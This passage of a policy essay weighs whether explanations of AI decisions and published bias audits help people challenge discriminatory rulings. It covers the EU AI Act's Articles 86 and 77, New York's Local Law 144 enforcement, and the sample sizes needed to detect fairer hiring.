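| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 28 | 7 | 35 | 13 |
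| An explanation that exposes the bias | 20 | 15 | 35 | 5 |

Both kinds of explanation cut total appeals from 50 to 35, but one leaves three more biased rulings in place than no explanation would, and the other leaves five fewer. A court that measured only total appeals or only trust couldn't tell the two apart.

The press release reports no comparison between sound and biased rulings, so the study doesn't show which of these patterns is closer to the truth. Participants also only imagined losing a case. Real defendants would have a lawyer's advice and more at stake, and might read an explanation more critically. To find out whether explanations help people appeal against the rulings that deserve it, researchers could plant a bias in half the cases and see whether explanations reduce intentions to appeal by less, or even increase them, in that half.

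### Is disclosure still worth requiring?

Supporters of a right to explanation argue that people can't challenge a decision they know nothing about. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without explanations, consumers of credit, insurance and housing can't contest unfair or discriminatory decisions, and deployers escape scrutiny. Austria's social ministry says in the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

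This is a good argument for access to reasons, but access alone leaves most of the work to the person with the least information. To challenge one decision, a refused applicant has to suspect a problem, ask for the explanation, recognise what is missing from it and pay for advice. People who can't afford a lawyer or don't speak the language well will do this less often, and they may belong to the groups that the system treats worst. Article 86 is also likely to have limited practical impact, according to an article published by the research programme AlgoSoc. It covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an existing right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

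Disclosure to outside auditors avoids much of this burden. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that enforce discrimination law can request documentation about a system from the national authority that supervises AI. If necessary, that authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. An enforcement body could then compare thousands of decisions that no applicant could see together. But much depends on capacity. When the Future of Privacy Forum described the new timetable, only a few countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, and several had not yet appointed supervisors.

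New York's experience also indirectly supports outside scrutiny. The Comptroller's staff could identify potential violations because the law had created a public duty that they could check. Without that duty, an employer's failure to test its tool would not have counted as a violation.

An auditor who sees only what operators choose to publish can still be misled. Suppose five employers have impact ratios of 0.9 for women and another five have ratios of 0.6. If all ten publish, the average is 0.75. If the five with low ratios stop publishing, the average rises to 0.9, and a city that tracked only published audits would record a large improvement even though no employer had treated anyone differently. Operators can also choose explanations that make a biased model look fair.

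Perhaps the most plausible benefit of disclosure is that it can change an employer's behavior even if nobody outside the company reads it. An employer that has to publish a ratio may discover a problem it had never measured, then fix or drop the tool to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. This pressure acts on the whole system rather than on single decisions. It is weaker where employers can publish nothing and expect the regulator not to notice, and the Comptroller's figures suggest that employers in New York could reasonably expect this.

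### Has disclosure changed hiring?

The Comptroller's audit examined enforcement of Local Law 144 and did not measure whether employers hired more fairly after it took effect. It therefore can't show whether published audits help women or minority candidates. Weak enforcement also doesn't show that transparency fails, because if many employers never published an audit, most candidates and researchers had nothing to react to.

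A study of hiring would need a large sample to show whether the law made selection fairer. Suppose employers' tools select 40% of men throughout, and the law raises the rate for women from 28% to 32%. The impact ratio then rises from 0.70 to 0.80, which meets the four-fifths threshold. By the same formula as for the loan applicants, researchers would need about 2,060 women from each period, before and after the change, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 300 women from each period, they would miss it about four times out of five.

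A small study that found no significant change wouldn't show that required transparency has no effect. To show that, researchers would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any improvement that matters, such as one that puts the change in women's selection rate between −1 and +1 percentage points. They would also need data from employers that didn't publish audits and a comparison with similar cities, because hiring changes for many other reasons.

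The EU's delay makes a better study possible. Researchers have until December 2027 to record how recruitment and lending systems treat different groups before the new duties apply. They could then compare older, exempt systems with those that have to comply. Systems wouldn't be assigned to the two groups at random, since companies decide when to redesign their products, but the comparison could include final decisions about applicants as well as the documents that companies publish.
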